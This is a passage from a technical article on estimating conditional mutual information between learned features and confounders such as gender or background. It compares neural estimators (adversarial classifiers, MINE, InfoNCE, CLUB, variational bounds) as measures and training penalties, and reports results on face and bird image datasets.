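The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. With Z = Y in the coin example, the CMI is 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits if the classifier that sees Z and Y outputs the true probabilities of C and the one that sees only Y always answers 50:50. With Z = C, the CMI is 0.469 bits, but the estimate is 0 if both classifiers ignore Z and output the true probabilities of C given Y.

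As a penalty, this estimator has the same effect on the encoder as the classifier bound, because the term log q(c|y) doesn't involve Z and so contributes nothing to the encoder's gradient. Adding the baseline classifier changes the estimate, but training is still an adversarial game with the same weaknesses.

The estimator can still be useful for measurement even though it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, recommend a similar difference of entropies for ordinary mutual information. They accept the loss of any guarantee because each cross-entropy can be estimated from a realistic number of samples even when the mutual information is large. Such an estimator is less suitable as a penalty, because training minimises the estimate and so favours representations for which it is too low.

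### Comparing real and shuffled cases

Another kind of bound uses a critic instead of predicting C. The critic is a network f that scores each combination of values. The bound compares the scores of real combinations with those of combinations with a shuffled confounder. If Z and C are related, a good critic can score the real combinations higher.

The mathematics comes from a result by Donsker and Varadhan about the divergence between any two distributions P and Q. For any bounded function f, with natural logarithms,

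D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P [f] − ln E_Q [exp f]

To prove the bound, we multiply the probabilities in Q by exp f and divide by E_Q [exp f] so that they add up to one. We call the resulting distribution G. The difference between the left and right sides is then D(P‖G), which cannot be negative. It is zero when G = P, which happens when f = ln(P/Q) plus any constant. The best critic thus measures how much more common a combination is in the real data than after shuffling.

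Belghazi and colleagues used this result to build the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE). They set P to the joint distribution of two variables and Q to the product of their marginal distributions, then trained a neural network as f by gradient ascent. Shuffling one variable within a batch gives samples from Q.

CMI involves three variables, so MINE needs an extra step. Seo and colleagues measure bias by subtracting two estimates, I(Z;C,Y) − I(Z;Y), each with its own critic. *HiMaCon* (2025), a study of how robots handle objects, uses four terms, which in the notation used here are:

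I(Z;C|Y) = I(Z;C) + I(Z,C;Y) − I(Z;Y) − I(C;Y)

Both identities are exact, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures how much text adds to numerical forecasts, also subtracts one MINE estimate from another. It uses the same critic architecture and data sample for both so that their biases match. This makes the errors more likely to cancel but doesn't guarantee it, because one estimate covers more variables and may be harder to fit.

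For training, Seo and colleagues avoid the subtraction, which they expected to make training less stable, by using a single critic for the joint information I(Z,Y;C). The critic scores real triples (z,y,c) against triples in which C has been shuffled across the whole batch:

I(Z,Y;C) ≥ E_real [f(z,y,c)] − ln E_shuffled [exp f(z,y,c)]

Subtracting the constant I(Y;C) from the right-hand side gives a lower bound on the CMI. In the coin example with Z = C, a perfect critic gives 1 bit of joint information, so the bound equals the correct CMI of 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. A critic that uses only Y gives 0.531 bits, which implies a CMI of 0. The bound is therefore informative about the encoder only once the critic has modeled the association between outcome and confounder.

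If the outcome takes only a few values, shuffling C separately within each outcome removes this burden. The real and shuffled triples then have the same association between C and Y, and the divergence between them is exactly the CMI. Either way, the encoder is trained against the critic, much as it would be against a classifier. The formula can also be unreliable on small batches, because a few rare combinations with very high scores can dominate the average of exp f, and a small batch may contain none of them.

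### Finding the real match among candidates

The contrastive bound, InfoNCE, turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question. For each case, take its features z and outcome y, and make a list of K possible confounder values. One is the real value, c₁. The other K − 1 come from cases with the same outcome, so they are draws from p(c|y). A critic scores every candidate, and the bound is

I(Z;C|Y) ≥ E ln [ exp f(z,c₁,y) / ( (1/K) Σₖ exp f(z,cₖ,y) ) ]

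Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) prove this conditional version in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*. We can see why it holds by putting the real value at a random position in the list and treating the critic as a classifier that guesses the position. The uncertainty about the position is initially ln K. The right-hand side is ln K minus the classifier's loss, which is the classifier bound applied to the information about the position. Z can help locate the real value only through what it reveals about C given Y, so this information is at most I(Z;C|Y).

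The bound never exceeds ln K, or log₂ K in bits, because no guess can provide more information than the real candidate's position contains. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits. A confounder with few values cannot carry that much information, but a short list of candidates still makes the bound underestimate the CMI. In the coin example with Z = C, the true CMI is 0.469 bits. With two candidates, even a perfect critic can identify the real one only when the two differ, which happens 18% of the time, so the bound is 0.18 bits. It rises to 0.38 bits with ten candidates and 0.46 bits with a hundred.

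Drawing the candidates within each outcome is essential. If they come from the whole dataset, the bound applies to the joint information I(Z,Y;C) when the critic takes Y as an input. Without Y as an input, it applies to I(Z;C), and the penalty becomes unconditional.

Sampling within each outcome is easy when the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis, but difficult when nearly every case has its own value of Y. Sordoni and colleagues offer two workarounds, developed for images and dialogue. One is to fit a model of p(c|y) and draw candidates from it. The resulting estimate is still a lower bound if the divergence between p(c|y) and the fitted model is subtracted from it. The other is to draw candidates from the whole dataset and give more weight to those that a separate critic scores as likely for the given y. As the number of candidates grows, this estimate converges to the true CMI, provided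 both critics are optimal.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization*, faced the same shortage in drug screening. Laboratories test drugs in batches, and differences between batches distort the measurements. Wang and colleagues wanted features of a drug's structure to share as much information as possible with features of its effects on cells, within each batch. Some batches contained too few drugs to supply many candidates, so they used candidates from every batch and weighted each one by the estimated probability that its features came from the batch in question.

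Wang and colleagues, however, were maximising a lower bound. The true information is at least as large as the bound, so a weak critic only makes the estimate conservative. When InfoNCE is minimised as a penalty, a weak critic or a short candidate list makes the representation appear more confounder-invariant than it is.

### An upper bound from a noisy encoder

An upper bound would avoid this problem. A workable bound uses the encoder's output distribution p(z|x), the only distribution of Z that is known exactly. Replacing p(z|y) with a fitted distribution in E log [p(z|c,y) / p(z|y)] is not enough, because p(z|c,y) is also unknown. Computing it requires averaging over all inputs with the same confounder and outcome.

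For this to be useful, the encoder has to be noisy. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), the network computes a mean and a covariance matrix from each input, and then draws Z from the normal distribution that they define. Since Z depends only on X and independent noise, C and Y add nothing to what X reveals about Z. Expanding I(Z;X,C|Y) in both possible orders therefore gives

I(Z;C|Y) = I(Z;X|Y) − I(Z;X|C,Y)

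Information is never negative, so the CMI is at most I(Z;X|Y), everything that Z reveals about the input beyond the outcome. That quantity still involves the unknown p(z|y). Replacing it with a fitted distribution r(z|y) adds a divergence, and this time the error makes the estimate larger:

I(Z;C|Y) ≤ I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z|y) )

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) uses this expression to compress representations and does not consider confounders. The earlier bottleneck method used a single distribution r(z) for all outcomes, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that this gives a looser bound. Even with the best r(z), the bound is looser by I(Z;Y), the information Z carries about the outcome, so minimising the bound directly discourages prediction.

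If p(z|x) and r(z|y) are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every feature, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Minimising the bound thus pulls the features of all cases with the same outcome towards a common centre. This removes traces of the confounder, but also all other differences between those cases.

Suppose the representation Z consists of the outcome Y and a fair coin flip that is part of the input but independent of the pair (C, Y). The CMI between Z and the confounder C given Y is then 0. But Z contains 1 bit of information about the input beyond Y, so the upper bound is 1 bit even if r(z|y) equals the true p(z|y).

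A loose bound can make the penalty favor the confounder it is meant to discourage. In the earlier example, the encoder could use either the confounder or the blurred cue to Y, which is right 80% of the time. Using the cue gives a prediction loss of 0.722 bits and an upper bound of 0.722 bits, although its CMI is 0. Using the confounder gives 0.469 bits for both, because it is the less noisy signal. The objective is therefore lower for the confounder at every value of β. With the exact CMI as the penalty, it would be lower for the cue once β exceeded 0.54.

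The remedy is to estimate the term that the bound ignores, I(Z;X|C,Y). This is the information about the input that remains after accounting for both outcome and confounder. Subtracting a lower bound on it gives

I(Z;C|Y) ≤ E D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z|y) ) − [lower bound on I(Z;X|C,Y)]

The result is still an upper bound, because underestimating the amount to subtract only raises the total. For the irrelevant coin, I(Z;X|C,Y) is 1 bit, so a perfect estimate reduces the bound from 1 bit to 0. If the lower bound is only 0.6 bits, the upper bound is 0.4 bits. For the blurred cue, subtracting the full 0.722 bits also brings the penalty to 0.

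Gupta and colleagues use this construction for the unconditional penalty, I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|C). They bound I(Z;X) with a divergence from a standard normal distribution and I(Z;X|C) with InfoNCE, drawing the candidates from cases with the same sensitive attribute. They doubled the weight on the InfoNCE term because this gave better results, but the resulting penalty can fall below the true I(Z;C).

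A conditional version would have to draw candidates that match in both confounder and outcome, which is again a problem when overlap is sparse. With only about two men with pneumonia per batch, as in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray data, the InfoNCE estimate for that group is at most 1 bit, so the upper bound would stay loose if the group's features carried many bits about the image. The penalty would then suppress ordinary detail in the cases that are already hardest to learn from.

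A decoder that reconstructs the input from Z, C and Y gives the lower bound H(X|C,Y) + E log q(x|z,c,y) without drawing candidates. This bound has the same form as the classifier bound. H(X|C,Y) is an unknown constant, so the decoder can guide training but cannot give the penalty's value in bits. *FL-Sailer* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses an unconditional version of this approach on measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in single cells. Its decoder receives technical confounders such as sequencing depth along with Z, so Z does not have to store them. However, the researcher must build a good generative model of the input, which Gupta and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer InfoNCE.

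With this kind of bound, the encoder and the auxiliary models can minimise the same objective together instead of training adversarially, because improving the fit of r(z|y), the critic or the decoder lowers the estimate. If an auxiliary model is poorly fitted to the current encoder, the penalty is too large.

### The contrastive log-ratio upper bound

Cheng and colleagues proposed an upper bound that needs neither a noisy encoder nor a model of the input. They call it the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB. Its conditional form compares how well a classifier predicts C for real cases and for cases in which C has been shuffled within each outcome:

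CLUB = E_real [log p(c|z,y)] − E_shuffled [log p(c|z,y)]

CLUB is an upper bound on the CMI, which is E_real [log p(c|z,y)] − E [log p(c|y)]. Among cases with outcome y, p(c|y) is the average of p(c|z,y) over all features. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. CLUB has the same first term as the CMI but subtracts the average of the logarithms, so it is at least as large as the CMI.

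The proof assumes the true p(c|z,y), but that is one of the unknown distributions. In practice researchers fit a classifier q(c|z,y) by maximum likelihood and use it in both places, and the guarantee is then lost. Write p(z,y)·q(c|z,y) for the joint distribution that the classifier implies. The fitted estimate exceeds the CMI by

D( shuffled ‖ p(z,y)·q(c|z,y) ) − D( real ‖ p(z,y)·q(c|z,y) )

The estimate is an upper bound only if the classifier's implied distribution is at least as close to the real data as to the shuffled data. A classifier that ignores Z and predicts C perfectly from Y fails this condition whenever the CMI is positive. It does equally well on real and shuffled data, so the estimate is 0, as in the adversarial game.

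Cheng and colleagues prove that if the classifier's average divergence from p(c|z,y) is at most ε, the CLUB estimate is either still an upper bound or within ε of the true value. Its worst-case shortfall is no better than that of the classifier bound, which also falls short by at most ε. One advantage of CLUB is that its value is never lower than the classifier bound computed with the same classifier. It also equals exactly 0 for any classifier when Z and C are independent given Y, since shuffling then leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

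At the other extreme, CLUB diverges when Z determines C. If Z = C, the true classifier gives zero probability to every value of C other than Z. In the coin example, C differs from Z in 18% of the shuffled cases, and each of these contributes the logarithm of zero, so the bound is infinite even though the CMI is only 0.469 bits. The estimate gets worse as the fitted classifier becomes more accurate. It is 1.19 bits when the classifier gives 99% probability to the value that Z indicates, 1.79 bits at 99.9%, and 3.59 bits at 99.9999%. When CLUB is used as a penalty, its large value pushes the encoder in the right direction, but it can overwhelm the prediction loss early in training, when the features still reveal the confounder clearly.

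### Choosing an estimator and training with it

| Estimator | Direction for the CMI | What it needs | What can go wrong when training minimises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (adversary) | Lower bound | A classifier that sees Z and Y; H(C\|Y) to report a value | The estimate falls because the classifier misses information in Z |
| Difference of two log-likelihoods | Neither | Classifiers with and without Z | Same as for the adversary; the reported value can also be too high |
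| Donsker-Varadhan (MINE) with one critic | Lower bound after subtracting I(Y;C) | A critic and shuffled confounder values | The critic misses information; rare high scores make small batches unreliable |
| InfoNCE | Lower bound, at most log K | Candidates with the same outcome | A short list or a weak critic makes the penalty too small |
| Divergence from r(z\|y) | Upper bound | A noisy encoder and a fitted r(z\|y) | The penalty removes useful information along with the confounder |
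| The same, minus a lower bound on I(Z;X\|C,Y) | Upper bound | Also a decoder, or candidates that match in C and Y | The bound stays loose where matching cases are rare |
| CLUB | Upper bound with the true p(c\|z,y), neither with a fitted one | A classifier and shuffling within each outcome | A weak classifier gives 0; the value diverges when Z determines C |

The bounds hold in these directions for population averages, but estimates from small samples add error. When the penalty applies to a prediction with few possible values, counting can replace all of these estimators.

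The loop below trains with the classifier bound, assuming that C takes a few values. It alternates between improving the adversary and the main network. Song and colleagues' setting corresponds to k = 10, while Seo and colleagues alternate once per epoch.

```
set H to the entropy of C given Y in the training data

repeat until training ends:

    # improve the adversary; keep the encoder fixed
    repeat k times:
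        draw a batch of cases (x, y, c)
        z = encoder(x)
        adversary_loss = -average of log q(c | z, y)
        update q to reduce adversary_loss

    # improve the encoder and predictor; keep the adversary fixed
    draw a batch of cases (x, y, c)
    z = encoder(x)
    prediction_loss = average loss of predictor(z) against y
    penalty = H + average of log q(c | z, y)
    update encoder and predictor to reduce
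        prediction_loss + beta * penalty

# check the result
freeze the encoder
train a new, stronger classifier to predict c from z and y
compute H minus its loss on held-out cases
```

For CLUB, the adversary's update stays the same, and the penalty becomes the average of log q(c|z,y) over the batch minus its average after shuffling C within each outcome. For MINE or InfoNCE, a critic replaces the classifier, and its update raises the bound. Choosing β is difficult with any of these bounds because the loss and the penalty can have gradients of very different sizes. Xu divides each term by the size of its gradient with respect to the features, so a single weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance.

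## How accurate the estimates are

CMI estimates need different kinds of accuracy depending on their use. Certifying that a finished representation is invariant requires an estimate that is correct, or at least not too low. Training an encoder requires only a gradient that points in the right direction, so that removing information about the confounder lowers the estimate. An estimate that is always 2 bits too high has the same gradient as the true CMI, and using one that is always half the true value is equivalent to halving β.

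Most accuracy tests check the estimated values, and most use ordinary mutual information rather than conditional mutual information (CMI). They still apply to CMI when the outcome is discrete, because CMI is then an average of the mutual information within each outcome. However, the estimate for each outcome uses only part of the data.

### Gaussian data with a known answer

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, generated pairs of 20-dimensional vectors, A and B, from a normal distribution. Each coordinate of A has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of B and is independent of all the others, so the true information in nats is

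I(A;B) = −10 ln(1 − ρ²)

They trained each estimator for 20,000 steps on batches of 64 pairs, raising the true information from 2 nats (ρ = 0.43) to 10 nats (ρ = 0.80) during training. In a second version, they cubed every coordinate of B, which leaves the true information unchanged because cubing is reversible.

| Estimator | Bias at 2 nats | Variance at 2 nats | Bias at 10 nats | Variance at 10 nats | Bias at 2 nats, cubed | Bias at 10 nats, cubed |
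|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.25 | 0.04 | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 5.99 |
| NWJ | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 0.66 | 4.70 |
| SMILE (τ = 1) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 2.16 |
| Flow model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 3.55 |

NWJ is closely related to MINE. Song and Ermon introduced SMILE, a version of MINE that clips the critic's scores to between −τ and τ in the average over shuffled pairs. The flow model is a generative estimator that fits the densities of A, B and the pair, then computes their mutual information from those densities.

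InfoNCE cannot exceed ln 64 = 4.16 nats with this batch size, which accounts for nearly all of its bias at 10 nats. NWJ has no such ceiling, but its variance explodes. Both NWJ and MINE average exp f over n shuffled pairs. For the best critic, exp f is proportional to the density ratio r, which is how much more common a pair is in the real data than after shuffling. Song and Ermon prove that

Var(average of r) ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

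where I is the true information in nats. With 64 pairs the right-hand side is 344 at 10 nats but only 0.0016 at 0.1 nats.

The variance does not grow exponentially when the confounder has few values. If C takes m values, the ratio is p(c|z)/p(c), and its variance is at most m − 1. For a yes-or-no confounder and a batch of 64, the variance of the average is therefore at most 0.016. The exponential growth matters for confounders such as a patient's identity, which can take thousands of values.

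On the cubed data, the awkward form of B was enough to raise the errors to between a quarter and a half of the true value, even at 2 nats. This is more worrying for a penalty, because an encoder trained under one can also store the confounder in an awkward form.

### Consistency checks on images

No formula gives the mutual information between real images, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates had the properties that true mutual information must have. They paired each image, either a handwritten digit or a small colour photograph, with a copy showing only its top rows.

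- When the copy shows nothing, the estimate should be zero. Every estimator passed except the generative one.
- Adding a second copy of the image on one side, and a more heavily masked copy on the other, should change nothing. MINE failed on the digits and the generative estimator failed on the photographs.
- Two independent image pairs should have twice the information of one. The generative estimator came close. The others failed unless very few rows were visible, and their ratios fell towards 1 as more rows appeared.

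In another experiment, with randomly scaled, rotated or shifted digits, InfoNCE had a ratio of 1.00 on both the second and third checks. An estimate stuck at its upper limit would also give 1.00 on both, so the perfect result on the second check may be very weak evidence of accuracy.

Generative estimators did badly when mutual information was low, and critics when it was high. A conditional penalty operates mostly where mutual information is low, which favours critics. Song and Ermon drew the harsher conclusion that the success of methods that optimise these estimates may have little to do with optimising information.

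### The logarithmic limit

Large mutual information is hard to certify from samples, and a better estimator cannot fix this. Suppose a procedure computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and for every distribution the bound is correct with 99% probability. McAllester and Stratos prove that, for N of at least 50, this bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. Certifying 100 bits would therefore take around 10¹⁴ samples.

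The idea is easiest to see in their related theorem about the divergence D(P‖Q), where P is known and only samples from Q are available. If Q is replaced with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise, the divergence from P to the mixture is at most ln N, because the mixture gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under P. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draws from P, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from Q. A procedure that often gave a value above ln N on samples from Q would therefore also do so too often on samples from the mixture, where any such value is wrong.

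Estimators without the guarantee can be much more accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested 128-dimensional Gaussian data with batches of 128 and a true value of 106.3 nats. InfoNCE returned 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, while their difference of entropies returned 104.2. But on randomly re-paired news articles and translations, where the true value is zero, the same method returned −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are small compared with the 120 bits it estimated between related articles, but they are larger in magnitude than the maximum CMI for a yes-or-no confounder, which is 1 bit.

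The logarithmic limit on lower bounds does not constrain estimates of small CMI. Even with 50 samples, it allows a lower bound of 12.8 nats, far more than a confounder with a few values can carry. But certifying invariance requires an upper bound on the CMI, which the theorem does not address.

### Why a low estimate is not a certificate

Continuous features create a separate problem for upper limits on the CMI. Suppose half the patients with each outcome are women, and one feature is a number between 0 and 1. If we divide that interval into 10¹² tiny cells, label each cell "male" or "female" at random, and have the encoder place each patient at random in a cell that matches their sex, then the feature determines sex and the CMI is 1 bit. Yet among 10,000 patients, almost certainly no two share a cell, and without the list of labels the data look just like data from a feature that is independent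 of sex. An upper limit that holds for every distribution with 95% confidence must therefore be about 1 bit nearly 95% of the time, even for a perfectly invariant representation.

Real encoders are unlikely to produce such an elaborate structure, but ruling it out requires an assumption. One option is to assume that the encoder is noisy, since noise blurs the cells together. Another is to assume that the data are normally distributed. *Efficient Sample-optimal Learning of Gaussian Tree Models* (2024) proves that, for three jointly normal variables, on the order of 1/ε samples are enough to distinguish a CMI of zero from a CMI of at least ε.

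A third option is to certify a classifier's predictions instead of the features, though the guarantee then covers only that classifier. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) constructs intervals for variables that take finitely many values, such as a classifier's yes-or-no output. If outcome, confounder and prediction each take two values and the true CMI is zero, an estimate from counts of N cases averages about 1/N nats and exceeds 3/N (0.003 nats for 1,000 cases) only about 5% of the time.

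### Tests of conditional independence

Testing whether Z and C are independent given Y is a weaker goal than finding an upper limit on their conditional mutual information. A test rejects independence when the data show dependence, but failing to reject does not prove independence. A test is valid at the 5% level if it rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Z and C are independent given Y. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when Y is continuous, a valid test also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given Y. It therefore detects dependence no better than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

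In outline, suppose the outcome Y is lung capacity, the confounder C is sex, and the features reveal sex. Suppose also that each patient's sex is stored in the fifteenth decimal place of their lung capacity. The exact value of Y then determines C, so the representation Z can add no information about C, and the CMI is zero. But the altered data are practically the same as the original data, so a test that detects no dependence in the altered data must also detect none in the original.

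Cases can share exactly the same value of a discrete outcome, such as a diagnosis, so the researcher can group them by outcome and test ordinary independence within each group, for instance by shuffling the confounder. If the estimate from the real data is higher than the estimates from all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1%. This works with any estimator, however biased, as long as the encoder wasn't trained on these cases. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that for discrete outcomes some test is valid at every sample size and detects any given dependence once the sample is large enough. The sample size it needs can be arbitrarily large, as the example with the cells shows.

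For continuous outcomes, Sutherland also shows that the problem remains even if the false alarm rate only has to settle at 5% or below eventually, for each independent distribution separately. Every such test still has dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however much data it receives. However, some of these tests do eventually detect all dependence above a chosen strength.

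These hidden decimal places probably don't cause most failures in practice. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies a popular kernel test and traces its false alarms largely to errors in estimating how the variables depend on Y. A researcher who knows p(c|y) can avoid the theorem's limit by drawing new confounder values from that distribution, but usually has to estimate it with a fitted model when the outcome is continuous.

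### Estimators built for the conditional case

The oldest of the common CMI estimators infer how dense the data are around each case from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists several versions that accept both continuous and categorical variables, so they suit data with continuous features and a yes-or-no diagnosis.

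Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, replaced distances with a classifier. Their method first creates artificial cases by replacing each confounder value with one drawn from a model g(c|y), or borrowed from a case with a similar outcome. A classifier then learns to tell real cases from artificial ones. If it gives a case probability γ of being real, γ/(1 − γ) estimates the density ratio, which goes into the Donsker-Varadhan formula. An imperfect g adds an error, but a second divergence cancels it exactly:

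I(Z;C|Y) = D( p(z,c,y) ‖ p(z,y)·g(c|y) ) − D( p(c,y) ‖ p(y)·g(c|y) )

In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, a simpler variant that subtracts one mutual information estimate from another performed best. They report good estimates in up to 100 dimensions, while the standard nearest-neighbour estimator, KSG, failed beyond 5. They also prove that a linear classifier does not work for this kind of estimation. For two correlated normal variables, it assigns both classes a probability of 50% in every case, so the estimated information is zero however strong the correlation.

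*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) estimates CMI with diffusion models, which gradually add noise to data and learn the score, the gradient of the log density, at each noise level. Applied to a representation Z, the method would learn the score of Z twice, once given Y and once given both C and Y. The CMI is the squared difference between the two scores, weighted and summed over noise levels. The estimate can never be negative, but any mismatch between the fitted scores makes it positive, even when the true scores coincide and the CMI is zero.

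### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), covers only unconditional mutual information. It found that no estimator performed best in every setting. Its most relevant test paired photographs so that the two images in each pair shared only information about their class, which determines the true mutual information. The estimators received each image as a vector of features from a trained network. The table gives the absolute errors in nats.

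| Estimator | 16 features, true value 0 | 16 features, true value 1 | 512 features, true value 0 | 512 features, true value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG (nearest neighbour) | 0.00 | 0.00 | too slow | too slow |
| WKL (nearest neighbour) | 0.00 | 1.00 | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion) | 0.07 | 0.18 | unstable | unstable |
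| MINDE-J (diffusion) | 4.06 | 4.14 | unstable | unstable |

The critics are very accurate here, even with 512 features. On raw images of digits, MINE's error was 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5, so compressing the images first helped a great deal. WKL's error equalled the true value at every level tested, as it would for an estimator that always returns zero, so its zero error at a true value of zero is not evidence of accuracy.

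The photographs are an easy case in one respect, because a trained network's features make an image's class easy to predict. An encoder trained against a critic leaves in the representation whatever information the critic could not detect, so estimates for penalised representations may not be accurate to 0.05 nats.

Small samples also make the estimates less accurate. In one configuration with one-dimensional variables, InfoNCE's error, averaged over a wide range of true values, fell from 3.07 nats with 100 samples to 1.65 with 500 and 1.07 with 10,000. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network to estimate information from whole datasets, reports that about 500 samples were not enough for KSG to reach some accuracy targets. A dataset may well contain fewer than 500 samples of a rare combination such as men with pneumonia.

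### What training needs

The impossibility theorems don't rule out a useful gradient, because they concern guarantees over every possible distribution. The gradient of the classifier bound is exact when the classifier is perfect. The gap between the bound and the CMI is then zero, its lowest possible value, so a small change to the encoder leaves the gap unchanged to first order, and the bound and the CMI have the same gradient. The further the classifier is from perfect, the less reliable the gradient becomes.

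Saturation shrinks the gradient. In InfoNCE, the gradient with respect to the real candidate's score is one minus the probability that the critic gives that candidate. If that probability is 99.9%, the gradient is 0.001, so the encoder gets almost no training signal when its features reveal the confounder most clearly. A very confident adversary has the same effect. High variance also harms training because each batch pushes the encoder in a different direction. Cheng and colleagues designed CLUB partly to avoid this by averaging log-probabilities instead of exponentials, which gives a few rare pairs less influence.

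If the critic cannot detect some information about the confounder, the estimate misses it and the gradient does not train the encoder to remove it.

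## Face and bird images: a neural lower bound as measure and penalty

Seo and colleagues tested the conditional penalty on photographs of faces and birds. They used critics both to train the encoder and to measure how much information about the confounder remained, so their scores need careful interpretation.

### The photographs

CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each labeled for 40 attributes. In the best-known task, a network predicts whether a person is blond, and gender is the confounder. The training set has 22,880 pictures of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men. The remaining pictures are split almost evenly, with 71,629 of women and 66,874 of men. A network can therefore lower its average loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

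Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. Its 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on land and half on water.

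The third dataset, FairFace, has 108,501 faces. The outcome is one of nine age groups, and the confounder is one of seven race groups.

Seo and colleagues started every experiment from ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They also resampled the training images to correct for unequal numbers of images per outcome. With equal numbers of each bird type in Waterbirds, the two backgrounds are roughly equally common, and the background matches the bird type in about 95% of images. Bird type alone then gives 0.71 bits of information about the background, and the features can add at most 0.29 bits.

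### Better accuracy from unchanged features

One experiment motivated the approach. Seo and colleagues trained a hair-colour network on CelebA, froze its encoder, and retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, on resampled images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, and unbiased accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies in the four groups, rose by 8. Because the encoder was frozen, its features still carried the same amount of information about gender.

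Seo and colleagues concluded that accuracy cannot show whether features are biased, and proposed measuring I(Z;C|Y), which they called Cobias, instead. But the experiment also supports a different conclusion, which later researchers drew. The features may not be the main problem, since retraining one layer helps blond men this much.

They condition on Y because of their causal graph, in which a "context prior" influences both the outcome and the confounder, and both of these shape the image. Gender is therefore associated with the features both because it affects the image directly and because it is correlated with hair colour, which also affects the image. Holding hair colour fixed blocks the path through hair colour and leaves only the direct effect.

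### Two critics for measuring, one for training

Seo and colleagues compute Cobias as I(Z;C,Y) − I(Z;Y), estimating each term with its own Donsker-Varadhan critic.

This difference would be awkward to use as a penalty because it can change with the critics' accuracy even when the features stay the same. Suppose the true terms are 0.9 and 0.5 nats, so the CMI is 0.4. If only the first critic lags behind the encoder and its estimate is 0.6 nats, the penalty is 0.1. If only the second lags and its estimate is 0.2 nats, the penalty is 0.7. The encoder can also lower the penalty by making Y easier for the second critic to detect, which is unrelated to the confounder.

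For training, they therefore use a single critic for the joint information I(Z,Y;C), which differs from the CMI only by a constant. In every epoch, they alternate between updating the critic to raise its estimate, with the encoder fixed, and updating the encoder and predictor to lower the prediction loss plus β times the estimate, with the critic fixed.

Seo and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with β = 5 and batches of 256 images. If half the images in each batch show blond people, about seven of them show men, so the critic has few examples for learning how the features of blond people differ by gender.

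They also tested a method that needs no confounder labels. It replaces a random 10% of the training labels with wrong ones on Waterbirds, and 20% on the other datasets. They argue that this noise weakens spurious correlations more than genuine ones.

### Group DRO

The main rival in these experiments is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. It replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group:

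min over encoder and predictor, max over groups g: average loss in group g

The algorithm from Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network on the weighted loss. Both this algorithm and the penalty need a confounder label for every training image, but only the penalty limits how much information the features carry about gender. The algorithm allows any amount as long as the predictor does well on blond men.

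Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO works only if something stops the network from memorising the training set. A large network can fit every training image, including the few blond men. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting has no effect. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Stopping training early raised this to 88.3% for Group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% for ordinary training.

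### Results on faces and birds

Each cell below gives Cobias, then worst-group accuracy, on test images.

| Outcome (confounder) | Ordinary training | With label noise | With penalty | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 0.435; 53.2% | 0.286; 66.9% | 0.111; 67.4% | 0.409; 77.6% | 0.045; 85.4% |
| Pale skin (gender) | 0.387; 59.6% | 0.192; 73.8% | 0.066; 68.7% | 0.346; 84.6% | 0.114; 85.5% |
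| Smiling (gender) | 0.126; 88.6% | 0.017; 88.7% | 0.011; 89.0% | 0.130; 89.6% | 0.024; 89.9% |
| Bird type | 0.482; 52.3% | 0.413; 58.2% | 0.107; 72.2% | 0.376; 72.4% | 0.098; 76.9% |
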